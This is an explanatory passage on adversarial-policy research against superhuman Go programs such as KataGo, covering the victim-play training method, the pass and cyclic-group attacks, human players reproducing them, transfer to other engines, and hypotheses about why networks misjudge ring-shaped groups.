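Wang and colleagues built their attack by changing KataGo's own training program. They call the result victim-play, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a version of the victim and keep its network fixed.
2. Give the adversary's network random starting weights.
3. Have the adversary play complete games against the victim, with the rules deciding the result.
4. Store the positions in which the adversary was to move, and train its network on its own search results and the results of the games.
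5. When the adversary wins often enough, switch to a stronger version of the victim and go back to step 3.

The victim's turns are left out of the training data because the adversary should learn to exploit the victim, not to imitate it.

The attacker has what Wang and colleagues call grey-box access. It can give the victim's network any position and read the output, but cannot see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has at least this much access. During games, the adversary can only place stones or pass under the usual rules.

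Wang and colleagues started the adversary from random weights because copying KataGo's would break the grey-box assumption, and because a random start makes the adversary more likely to explore unusual strategies instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. A random network loses almost every game at first, so it learns very little from wins and losses. KataGo's auxiliary targets help because even a lost game shows which points each side owned at the end.

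The adversary's network was also much smaller than the victim's. It had 6 residual blocks and 96 channels, while the victim, KataGo's June 2022 network, had 40 blocks and 256 channels. Wang and colleagues measured that evaluating the victim's network once took about 48 times as much computation as evaluating the adversary's.

### Predicting the victim's replies

Ordinary tree search assumes the opponent will find good replies. This makes it poor at setting traps, since one strong reply can make a trap look bad even if the actual opponent would never play that reply.

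Suppose a trap wins if the victim plays the natural reply and loses if the victim finds the one refutation. The victim's policy head gives the natural reply a probability of 98% and the refutation 2%. A search that looks for the victim's best reply will eventually concentrate on the refutation and rate the trap near −1. If the search instead draws replies from the victim's policy head, the trap's average value is 0.98 × (+1) + 0.02 × (−1), or +0.96.

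The adversary's search uses this idea and is called Adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. On the adversary's turns, it picks moves with nearly the same formula as KataGo. On the victim's turns, it takes a reply from a model of the victim. The average value of a move also changes to

$$\bar V = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,v(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}$$

where the sum runs over the positions examined beyond that move. The weight $w(x)$ is 1 if the adversary is to move or the game has ended, and 0 if the victim is to move. The search therefore ignores the adversary's value estimates for positions where the victim is to move, which its training data don't contain.

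Wang and colleagues tested three ways of modelling the victim:

| Version | Source of the victim's reply | Cost of predicting a reply |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | A draw from the victim's policy head | One network evaluation |
| A-MCTS-S++ | A draw from the policy head's output, averaged over rotated and reflected boards | Up to 8 evaluations |
| A-MCTS-R | A new search with the victim's network | One evaluation per simulated visit |

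The averaging in S++ matches what KataGo does by default when it plays without search. R can copy the victim's full search settings, but the victim may still choose a different move because its search involves chance. S and S++ assume the victim does not search, so they tend to underestimate a victim that does.

R soon requires a lot of computation. If the adversary uses 600 visits and simulates 100 victim visits at each of the victim's turns, one move takes about 60,000 extra evaluations. Simulating only part of the victim's search can still help. Wang and colleagues examined five positions in which an adversary using S++ had given up a winning position against KataGo, which was searching with a million visits. R found the right move in all five, with 10 simulated visits in two of them and 100,000 in the hardest. The researchers picked these positions because S++ had failed there, so the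 result doesn't show how much R would raise the overall win rate.

They also proposed training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim makes after searching. Each prediction would then take as little compute as in S, but copying the network requires access to its weights.

### Raising the victim's strength

An untrained adversary might never win a game against the strongest KataGo and would have little to learn from. Victim-play therefore uses a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are networks saved throughout its training, so Wang and colleagues could begin with an older one.

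The first adversary trained against six KataGo checkpoints in turn, all playing without search. It started with the strongest 20-block network, from around a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and ended with the June 2022 network. It moved on to the next checkpoint whenever it won more than half its games.

A later run used a longer curriculum of 28 stages that began with a much weaker 6-block network. Once the adversary reached the June 2022 network, the curriculum increased the victim's visits, mostly by doubling, from 1 to 131,072. From 2 visits on, the adversary had to win more than 75% of its games before advancing. The last stages used the most compute because the compute needed to generate a game rises roughly in proportion to the victim's visits.

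An adversary trained through a curriculum can get worse at beating earlier victims. The first adversary's win rate against the 20-block checkpoint it started with fell to around 22% as it adapted to the June 2022 network. In a separate test, an adversary trained against the older checkpoint did better against that checkpoint than against the June 2022 network, so at least some of the weaknesses it exploited were specific to one stage of KataGo's training.

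### The pass attack

The first adversary, called the pass-adversary, took 20.4 V100 GPU-days and about 92,000 games to train. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 0.13% of the computing that went into the June 2022 network. Using 600 visits per move, the pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against that network, which played without search. It was still a terrible Go player, and a novice on the team beat it overwhelmingly.

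In a typical game, the adversary secures one corner and scatters loose stones through the areas KataGo controls. A human player would consider these stones dead and KataGo far ahead. KataGo then passes, and the adversary passes too, which ends the game with the loose stones still on the board.

In a hypothetical final position, each player has 80 stones on the board, and 50 of the adversary's are loose stones in KataGo's area. The adversary's corner contains 60 empty points. The other 141 empty points are in areas that touch stones of both colours, so neither player scores them under Tromp-Taylor rules.

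| | Stones | Empty points counted | Tromp-Taylor score | Score if the players remove the loose stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 80 | 60 | 140 | 90 |
| KataGo | 80 | 0 | 80 | 271 |

Not counting komi, the adversary wins by 60 points, but people who agreed that the loose stones were dead would score the game as a 181-point win for KataGo. The matches used KataGo's relaxed version of the rules, but this doesn't help KataGo if it passes before its surrounding groups are pass-alive.

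Wang and colleagues studied 250 of the games in detail. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three without passing. After its final move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. Its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by an average of about 86.

The adversary's much smaller network predicted these games well. Near the end, its score estimate was typically off by less than two points, while KataGo's was off by about 223. A neural network can therefore learn to evaluate such positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo fails because these positions look so different from those in its self-play games. The adversary's accuracy fits this explanation, since its training games were full of such positions.

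Simple opponents could also exploit KataGo's passing. Without search, the 20-block checkpoint lost every game to a program that played random legal moves. The June 2022 network did better, but as Black it lost 45% of its games to a program that played random moves as close to the edge as possible. Most of these programs' wins depended on White's komi. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned to do more than fill the board with loose stones.

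The attack stopped working once KataGo used a small amount of search. With A-MCTS-S, the adversary won only 15.3% of its games when KataGo had 8 visits. With A-MCTS-R, it won 87.8% at 8 visits but 8% at 16, and neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits. One likely reason is that the search only has to look two moves ahead, through KataGo's pass and the adversary's pass, to reach the end of the game, where it uses the exact score instead of the value head's estimate.

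### The dispute over scoring

Critics regarded the pass attack as a technicality. Lan and colleagues point out that players normally capture or remove dead stones before applying Tromp-Taylor scoring. They argue that the adversary still loses to KataGo "based on realistic judgments". Others suspected that KataGo passed early because it had learned or been configured to end games as people do.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was given. They had switched off the optional settings that encourage human-like passing. The network also receives the rules as part of its input, and it had trained on these rules more often than on any other combination. KataGo's author estimates that these rules still made up only a few per cent of its training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% if one ignores differences that shouldn't matter here.

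The reply rules out politeness as an explanation. KataGo's value head was supposed to predict the result under the rules in force, and it was confidently wrong in nearly every game. But Lan and colleagues are right that the attack reveals little about KataGo's understanding of Go fights. KataGo reasonably judged the loose stones dead and could have captured them by playing on. Its mistake was to pass before doing so. Even a small search corrected this mistake, so the attack was also weak evidence about KataGo as people normally use it.

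### A rule against early passing

Wang and colleagues then added a hand-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory, meaning areas that KataGo's code can prove the opponent could never take. Until then, the program removes the pass from the list of moves after each search. It also prevents KataGo from playing inside its pass-alive territory, where KataGo might otherwise fill its own liberties and eventually lose the area.

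The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched network without search. Because the patch only restricts passing and moves inside safe territory, these losses are strong evidence that the adversary had depended on the early pass. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly in normal play. The patched network won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits, a deficit of about 30 Elo points.

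The rule has drawbacks. It makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents. It also creates a new weakness in seki, where attacking first loses stones. In one position, Black was winning by 8.5 points and only needed to pass. The unpatched network passed, but the patched one had to play into the seki, lost the stones there and lost the game by 25.5 points. Wang and colleagues discovered this problem when they trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo checkpoint. That adversary repeatedly set up such positions to beat the patched network, but it lost to the unpatched one.

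According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the patch was meant to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack. The patch ruled out early passing, so games usually continued until every point on the board belonged to a provably safe group or its territory. A new adversary, trained from random weights against the patched network, learned to win by capturing large ring-shaped groups.

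## The cyclic-group attack on KataGo

A cyclic group is a connected group of stones that forms a loop around other stones. The new adversary gets KataGo to build one, surrounds it from the outside and captures it. The diagram shows a small invented example, with X for Black's stones and O for White's.

```
 . O O O O O O .
 O X X X X X X O
 O X O O O a X O
 O X O O O O X O
 O X X X X X X O
 . O O O O O O .
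```

Black's sixteen stones form the ring, with seven white stones inside it and a white chain around it. The ring and the inner white stones share their last liberty, the point marked a. If it is Black's turn, Black plays there, captures the seven stones and has plenty of room for two eyes. If it is White's turn, White plays there and captures the whole ring. In real games the ring is longer and the danger builds up over many moves, so the defender has many chances to act.

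### One game, move by move

A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team analysed one typical game in detail. KataGo's June 2022 network played Black, with 1,600 visits per move and the rule against early passing, and the adversary played White.

The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10, and a strong human in KataGo's place would also have had a large advantage by then. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group in one quadrant, which players would normally judge dead. Elsewhere it mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that this helped later, because a program that is already strong in the centre can safely ignore many moves there.

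At move 74 the adversary started to use the apparently dead stones. Over the next hundred or so moves it slowly surrounded KataGo's stones in the upper left, which had formed an isolated group connected in a ring. At move 189 KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The moves that saved it were so simple that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found them. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that the ring could not be saved. The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo could not make up the points.

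In these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning hardly changes during the encirclement. It typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the collapse sometimes comes many moves after the game is lost. In some games the estimate swings back and forth before collapsing. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

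As long as the ring still has enough liberties, a human defender can save it by connecting it to another group, capturing some of the stones around it, or capturing the group inside. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say that capturing the inside group is trivial against the later versions of the attack that they studied, because its stones have few liberties and cannot be defended. They expect an amateur to make the right decision virtually every time.

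The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In each, KataGo had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn with correct play. The adversary sometimes missed the chance because its search underestimated KataGo and predicted that it would leave the ring undefended for another turn. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement, but mostly with moves it might have played anyway to finish off a game it was winning, so these games don't show that it had recognised the danger.

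### Win rate and cost

With 4,096 visits per move, the June 2022 network lost 973 of 1,000 games to the adversary. With the rule against early passing, it lost 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%). The adversary had trained against the version with the rule, so its wins against the version without it confirm that it was not exploiting a side effect of the rule. KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move. Simple scripted strategies, such as playing near the edge or mirroring the opponent's moves, hardly ever beat the network with the rule, even when it played without search.

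The adversary forms rings only on boards of 12×12 or larger, and it wins only on those boards.

Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or about six years on a single V100 chip. It trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo trained on, but Wang and colleagues estimate that it used 14% as much computing as KataGo because the high-visit games late in its training took more computing. Less training would have produced an attack almost as good at 4,096 visits. At that setting, the adversary won 65% of its games against the patched network after 750 GPU-days and 94% after 1,206.

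The 14% figure also depends on how much compute was used to train KataGo, which nobody recorded in full. KataGo's developers documented 6,730 GPU-days for training up to a network that had learned from 1.2 billion stored positions. Volunteers' computers generated the data after that, and the June 2022 network had learned from 2.9 billion positions in all. Wang and colleagues scaled up the documented compute in proportion and got 15,881 GPU-days. They regard this as a lower bound, since the volunteers' games used larger networks on average and more search. Tseng and colleagues later estimated 21,681 GPU-days for the same network. The adversary's compute is the same in both papers, so its share falls to about 10% with the higher estimate for KataGo.

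### From groups short of liberties to rings

The adversary came to use rings only later in its training. To follow its development, the expert looked at games from about ten points in training, with five games against each of four versions of KataGo at each point. With so few games, the dates below are approximate and some of the explanations are informed guesses.

Early in training, the adversary did well only against a weak KataGo checkpoint. That checkpoint often misjudged liberties, but the expert found no consistent plan in the adversary's wins.

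After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat KataGo's June 2022 network playing without search. It lured KataGo into building one large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with kos and single stones in atari. When the group had two liberties left, KataGo often filled one itself to keep two parts of the group connected, and the adversary captured the group by filling the other. In one example, KataGo could have saved the main group by giving up a few stones at the bottom of the board, but it tried to save those too and lost its entire right side. A minority of the groups it lost this way were rings. The attack resembles Leela Zero's trouble with the liberties of large groups. It almost always failed when KataGo had 4,096 visits.

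From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings. At first these also worked only against KataGo without search, and the adversary did not consistently beat stronger searches until nearly 500 million steps. The expert attributes this to the delay between the last move that could save the group and the group's capture. If the delay is only a move or two, the search detects the capture in advance. Successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits seemed to need a delay of at least three moves, and late in training the adversary learned to build rings with longer delays.

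Most of the computing went into this second half of training. Tseng and colleagues report that the first version of the adversary that could beat the June 2022 network without search had used 164 GPU-days, about 7% of the final total. Its attack did not yet rely on rings.

As the adversary learned to beat strong networks, it won less often against the weak early checkpoint. The expert doubts that the checkpoint understood the trap any better than the strong networks did. The checkpoint seems to play many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happen to save the large group. The stronger networks waste fewer moves on defence, so they are less likely to escape by luck.

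### The adversary loses to a novice

Tony Wang, an author of the first paper and a novice at Go, played two games against the strongest version of the adversary. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he won by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black.

The team also put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Lower kyu numbers indicate stronger players. GNU Go, an old program without a neural network, ranks at 10 to 11 kyu on the same server.

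The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because it used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary's attacks often fail even against other KataGo checkpoints.

### Trying the attack on other programs

Wang and colleagues also matched the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings both programs won most of their games against the June 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits, so they were probably superhuman too.

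The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the difference between the two rates means little. Two of the wins over Leela Zero listed on *Transfer*, another page of the project's website, had margins of 354.5 and 367.5 points. On a board with 361 points and a komi of 6.5, these are the largest margins possible for Black and White, so in both games the adversary ended up owning the entire board. (Leela Zero could not resign in these matches.)

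In February 2023, a commenter on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took these low win rates as a sign that the flaw was particular to KataGo. Tony Wang replied for the team that the adversary had won these games with the cyclic attack. He added that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would have a rating of about 3,245, among the best 250 in the world. A player that loses to novices could not win that often through skill. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

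Wu gave more direct evidence in the same discussion. He had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero, on positions with cyclic groups, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thought the adversary won less often against other programs mainly because it had trained specifically against KataGo. Other programs may also tend to play moves that happen to make the ring harder to set up.

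The adversary's win rate depends on both how badly a program misjudges a ring and how well the adversary can steer it into building one. Wu's tests separate these two factors. The adversary had learned to steer KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played other programs, so it could have a low win rate against a program that severely misjudges rings. Tseng and colleagues later saw a similar rate against their own transformer-based program, with the original adversary winning 2.5% of its games when the program used 512 visits.

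### A human player carries out the attack

A person can adjust the plan to whatever the opponent does. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the authors, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy himself, without computer help. The LessWrong post gives a recipe for human players:

1. Build a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room to live.
2. Let the program surround it, and put a loose line of stones around the program's surrounding group so that it cannot escape. This outer line does not need to be able to live.
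3. Start filling the ring's liberties, even if a count suggests that the ring will win the race.

The program then tends to play elsewhere until it is too late. Here the attacker intends the inner group to live, but the one in the game described above looked dead, so the attack does not depend on whether the inner stones are alive. The attacker also needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

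Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each running at 100,000 visits, a setting at which even top professionals normally lose to them. The KataGo network was newer than the June 2022 version and should have been at least as strong. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available there. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

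He also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. With a nine-stone handicap, the weaker side has nine stones on the board before the opponent's first move. A top professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

The published positions show how slowly these attacks develop:

| Opponent | Start of the trap in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
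|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 |
| JBXKata005 | move 41 | move 133 | move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine-stone handicap | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 |

In the handicap game, the encirclement at move 141 still had many defects, and the bot could easily have made its group live or captured important stones. Leela Zero could also have saved its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around it. The attack does not always work. Pelrine won six of nine further games against Leela Zero playing with only 4,096 visits.

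By mid-2023, according to Wang and colleagues, other people had used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a closed program from the Chinese company Tencent. Tseng and colleagues also list Golaxy, another closed Chinese program, as vulnerable.

These human wins are much better evidence of a shared flaw than the automatic transfer rates. Nobody had to train a new adversary for each program, and in FineArt's case outsiders had no access to the network. The programs may still fail for different reasons, but Tseng and colleagues consider a common cause more likely because the programs share so much of their design.

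### The dispute over "superhuman"

The LessWrong post argues that if strong human players can beat the best Go programs, those programs are probably not superhuman. The commenter who had raised the question of transfer objected that the players were using a strategy that a KataGo-style program had found, using about 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The post's author compared this to normal chess preparation, saying that a player who beat Magnus Carlsen with an opening suggested by a computer would still get the win. The commenter replied that millions of queries to a perfect simulation of Carlsen would make it doubtful who had really beaten him.

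The comparison with Carlsen also fails after the first game, because he would look for what went wrong and avoid it next time, whereas a fixed KataGo network can lose to the same plan repeatedly. Wang and colleagues make a related point about ratings on KGS, where people can play a bot many times and adjust to its habits while the bot stays the same. This makes the contest unequal, but people do use such programs this way, so the inequality is not a reason to discount the losses.

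Most of the disagreement is about what "superhuman" means. If it means that no human can beat KataGo by any strategy, KataGo has not been superhuman since Pelrine's games.

Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if an all-knowing observer could never get a substantially better result by asking a person of ordinary skill to take over some decisions. To count against the system, the person must do better consistently and on purpose, without hindsight. The observer chooses the moment, so the person does not need to know in advance where the program will fail. KataGo fails this test in the game described above, where an amateur who took over at move 189 could have saved the ring and handed back a winning position.

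## Why the networks misjudge cyclic groups

Any explanation of why KataGo fails to defend such rings must account for two facts. The error is specific to rings, and programs that different teams trained separately all make it. The possible causes are the way a convolutional network probably counts, the scarcity of endangered rings in the training games, and self-play itself. More than one may contribute.

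### Counting around a loop

Wu explained his hypothesis in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, because information about a long group has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Training also adjusts each layer's weights separately, so the layers don't have to learn to carry out one general procedure together.

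Under these conditions, a natural way to count a group's liberties is to add up partial counts. If a count of three reaches a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own to the north, the count that continues west is four. Counts travelling east work the same way. Adding a stone's own liberties to the totals from both sides gives the count for the whole group.

Let $a_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and assume for simplicity that no liberty touches two stones of the group. After $t$ steps in each direction, the total at stone $i$ is

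$$c_i(t) = \sum_{k=-t}^{t} a_{i+k}$$

A row of stones has nothing to add beyond its two ends, so the total stops growing once it covers the row. In a ring of 12 stones, stone 1 follows stone 12, so the total keeps growing. The table gives the total at stone 5 for a 12-stone row and a 12-stone ring. Both have three liberties, one next to each of stones 1, 5 and 9.

| Steps in each direction | Row of 12 stones | Ring of 12 stones |
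|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 16 | 3 | 9 |

After 16 steps, a ring that the opponent can fill in three moves has a count of nine, so it would seem to be winning a capturing race that it is about to lose. A real network does not have to keep adding in every layer, so the table only illustrates what goes wrong when a rule that works for rows is applied to a ring.

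Ordinary code avoids the problem by keeping a list of the points it has already visited. Wu points out that code without this list is shorter, needs less memory and still works on every group without a loop. A network could likewise learn either of two rules. The first counts the distinct empty points next to the group. The second passes a sum from stone to stone without turning back, and subtracts a correction where the same empty point touches the group from several sides. The two rules agree on almost every group in normal play, so the training data hardly favour the correct one, and a small difference in how easy they are to learn can decide which one the network learns.

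According to Wu, small loops cause no trouble. The ring of stones around a one-point eye is small enough for a few layers to span, and it occurs in practically every game. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is qualitatively right.

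### Liberties or eyes

Wu believes that the same fault affects how the networks count eyes, and he has recommended that researchers look there first. If a ring has one eye and the count of that eye travels around the loop, the network counts two or more eyes. In the training games, groups with at least two eyes almost always survive, whatever surrounds them. Counting one eye twice should therefore lead a network to rate the ring as almost certainly safe.

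Counting liberties twice has a less predictable effect than counting eyes twice. A group without eyes will die if every group around it has two eyes, however many liberties it starts with, so a high liberty count doesn't determine whether a group lives. Different networks may respond differently to a count higher than any in their training. Eyes should also be easier to trace inside a network, because the number of eyes matters only up to two.

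KataGo's behaviour under attack gives the eye version some indirect support. KataGo receives an input that marks groups with three or fewer liberties. If it only overcounted liberties, this input should correct the error a few moves before the capture, but its estimate often collapses just one move before. A low liberty count would not correct a mistaken count of two eyes, because a group with two small eyes and no other liberties is safe. Another possible explanation is that KataGo fails to use the liberty input properly in such unfamiliar positions.

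Loops also change which eyes are real. Players call an eye false if the stones around it are not securely connected, because the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. If a loop also connects those stones the long way around, the opponent can't cut them apart, and the eye may be real. Wang and colleagues report that Wu later built training positions that contrast rings with different numbers of such eyes. To judge a ring correctly, a network therefore has to avoid repeated counts and also recognise a connection that may run across half the board.

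### Breaking the loop with one stone

The LessWrong post questions whether repeated counting fully explains the misjudgment, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo fails specifically when a large loop is present. He had edited positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the loop while keeping the inner group surrounded.

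The invented ring from the previous section shows how this is possible. On the right, the stone in the ring's upper left corner has changed from black (X) to white (O).

```
   loop closed           loop broken

 . O O O O O O .       . O O O O O O .
 O X X X X X X O       O O X X X X X O
 O X O O O a X O       O X O O O a X O
 O X O O O O X O       O X O O O O X O
 O X X X X X X O       O X X X X X X O
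 . O O O O O O .       . O O O O O O .
```

Black's remaining stones still form one connected group, and the inner white stones still can't get out, because diagonal neighbours are not connected. The last liberty is at point a on both boards, and whoever plays there first makes the capture. For a person the two positions are practically the same.

In Wu's tests, KataGo consistently went wrong when the surrounding group linked back to itself and had no trouble when it did not. Both cases had a surrounded group inside, so the loop is the trigger. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

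Wang and colleagues used the same kind of edit to study the network's activations. They compared four pairs of boards:

| Source of the position | Difference between the two boards | State of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two adjacent stones change colour | Dead |
| An author's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead |
| Adapted from a game against the adversary | One stone moves by one point | Alive |
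| Same game, as a control | The latest move differs | Loop already broken on both boards |

In the first three pairs, the edit doesn't change which groups live or die, or what the best next moves are. The score stays the same or, in the author's game, changes by at most a point. Yet many KataGo networks evaluate the two boards in each pair very differently when the ring is dead.

The clearest difference appeared in layer 26, about 60% of the way through the June 2022 network. Most of the 256 channels there had similar values on both boards, but two or three differed sharply across the whole board, not only near the ring. The same channels stood out in the hand-built position and in the author's game, and more faintly when the ring was alive. The effect disappeared in the control pair, so these channels do not react to just any changed stone.

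Wang and colleagues then compared nine networks from KataGo's training run, with the June 2022 network in the middle. The two newest had trained partly on games that started from ring positions. On the closed ring from the author's game, those two differed from the June 2022 network far more than the other six did. The newest network was almost the same as the June 2022 one up to about layer 11 and clearly different from around layer 21 onward. In layer 26, the largest differences were in the channels that respond when someone breaks the loop.

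These results confirm that the network responds internally to the loop itself, but they don't show that it counts anything repeatedly. Wang and colleagues caution that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause, because the networks already diverge in earlier layers. A channel that changes across the entire board could also encode the network's estimate of who is winning, which would differ between the two boards whatever caused the wrong evaluation. The sign of the activations depends on whose turn it is, which fits this reading. The pair with the living ring is partial evidence against it, since the same player is ahead on both boards, but the network may still rate one lead as safer than the other.

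Wang and colleagues compared activations without overwriting any, so their results can't show how much of the misjudgement passes through these channels. Activation patching, which researchers used to trace ladder breakers in Leela Zero, could help determine this.

The depth at which the networks diverge is compatible with repeated counting. A count that advances two points per block takes about 15 blocks to go once around a ring of 30 stones, so errors from repeated counting should build up in the middle of the network, but many other errors about large shapes would also appear there.

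Two observations don't fit a strict version of the hypothesis. First, KataGo can also misjudge a ring with one stone missing, which has no closed path. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network treats such a group as a ring. This would make sense if it processes stones that can still be connected as if they already were. Second, the adversary's earlier attack mostly captured large groups that were not rings. Repeated counting around a loop can't explain those captures, so rings may be the worst case of a wider weakness in judging large groups.

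One of the researchers who studied ladders in Leela Zero wrote in the LessWrong discussion that a group had also looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far. The researcher thought it would probably not be very hard to get a rough idea of why the cyclic attack works.

### A transformer trained by self-play

Wu's account depends on convolutions passing information only between neighbours. A transformer's attention mechanism does not have this restriction. When Wu wrote his comment, he knew of nobody who had tested a transformer in Go and said he had no idea whether it would do better.

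Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, while keeping KataGo's input features and output heads. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2×2 points and processes them in 16 layers. It learned only from self-play games between transformers. To save compute, the researchers began with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 and 16 layers, training each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it played its own.

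The run took 563 V100 GPU-days, less than 3% of the estimate for the June 2022 KataGo network. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the program had an estimated rating of 3,877 at 32,768 visits per move, about the level of the strongest professionals. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. In the third, it got into trouble during a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger, which earlier programs had also misplayed. KataGo had trained on hand-made positions to fix this weakness, but the transformer had not, and the weakness seems to have reappeared. This is only one game, but it suggests that changing the network's design doesn't make up for missing training examples.

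The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, but the four wins shown on the website were by 86.5 to 130.5 points. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, after which it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits.

In one of these games, the transformer captured the group inside its ring at move 255, which would normally save the ring. The adversary then played back into the empty space and built a new inner group. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine also used a cyclic attack to beat the transformer at 65,536 visits.

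To test whether the new adversary exploited something peculiar to transformers, Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block convolutional network with similar self-play settings for 121 GPU-days. The adversary was also highly effective against this network, though it had trained against the transformer. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and neither became less vulnerable later. The convolutional network began losing to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust. The networks' vulnerability could have grown without their judgement getting worse, because weaker networks may save more of their rings by accident, as with the early KataGo checkpoint.

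This experiment shows that a network can have the flaw without convolutions. *Vision transformer* claims that the result rules out convolutions as the root cause, but they could still contribute to KataGo's version of the flaw. The result also doesn't refute repeated counting. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but to count a group's liberties it must still work out which stones belong to the group, which may take many steps if the group is long and winding. A transformer could also learn to add up partial counts along the stones, and that rule would fail on rings in the same way.

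The experiment weakens the idea that distance alone causes the problem. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards, although attention reaches the whole board at once. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the flaw.

### A hybrid network trained on human games

A second experiment seems at first to suggest the opposite. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two 10-block networks. One had only residual blocks, as in AlphaZero. The other, the hybrid ResTNet, had seven residual blocks and three transformer blocks, and had already proved better at recognising ladders. Both learned from the same million games by highly ranked human players on the online server Tygem, and neither used self-play.

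The first test used 24 games in which the original adversary had drawn KataGo into forming a ring. Each network predicted who would own the points of the board at the end, on a scale from −1 to +1. A confident prediction for the wrong player has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither player, has an error of 1. The residual network's mean squared error was 2.58, so it was confidently wrong much of the time. The hybrid's error was far lower, at 1.07, but still about the same as if it had always predicted 0. If every prediction were either completely right or completely wrong, the two errors would correspond to failure rates of about 65% and 27%.

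In the second test, each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already had a ring on the board. Its attack succeeded in 70.44% of the games against the residual network and 23.91% of those against the hybrid. Ju and colleagues give margins of error of about three percentage points, calculated as if all 720 games were independent. But games from the same position share the same ring, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

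The hybrid's 23.91% can't be compared with the transformer's 2.5% against the same adversary because their games started from different positions. The transformer's games began on an empty board, so the adversary first had to get its opponent to build a ring, while the hybrid's games began with the ring in place. The transformer lost 78% of its games to an adversary that had trained against it. Ju and colleagues used only the adversary trained against KataGo, so their result doesn't show how well the hybrid would resist an opponent trained to beat it.

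Unlike a plain transformer, the hybrid also handles every point of the board separately instead of in 2×2 patches, and it begins with convolutions, which pick up local shapes well. In Ju and colleagues' tests on 9×9 boards, an all-transformer network won 39.85% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, an all-residual network won 54.60%, and the best hybrid won 60.80%. A plain transformer may therefore make poor use of attention in Go.

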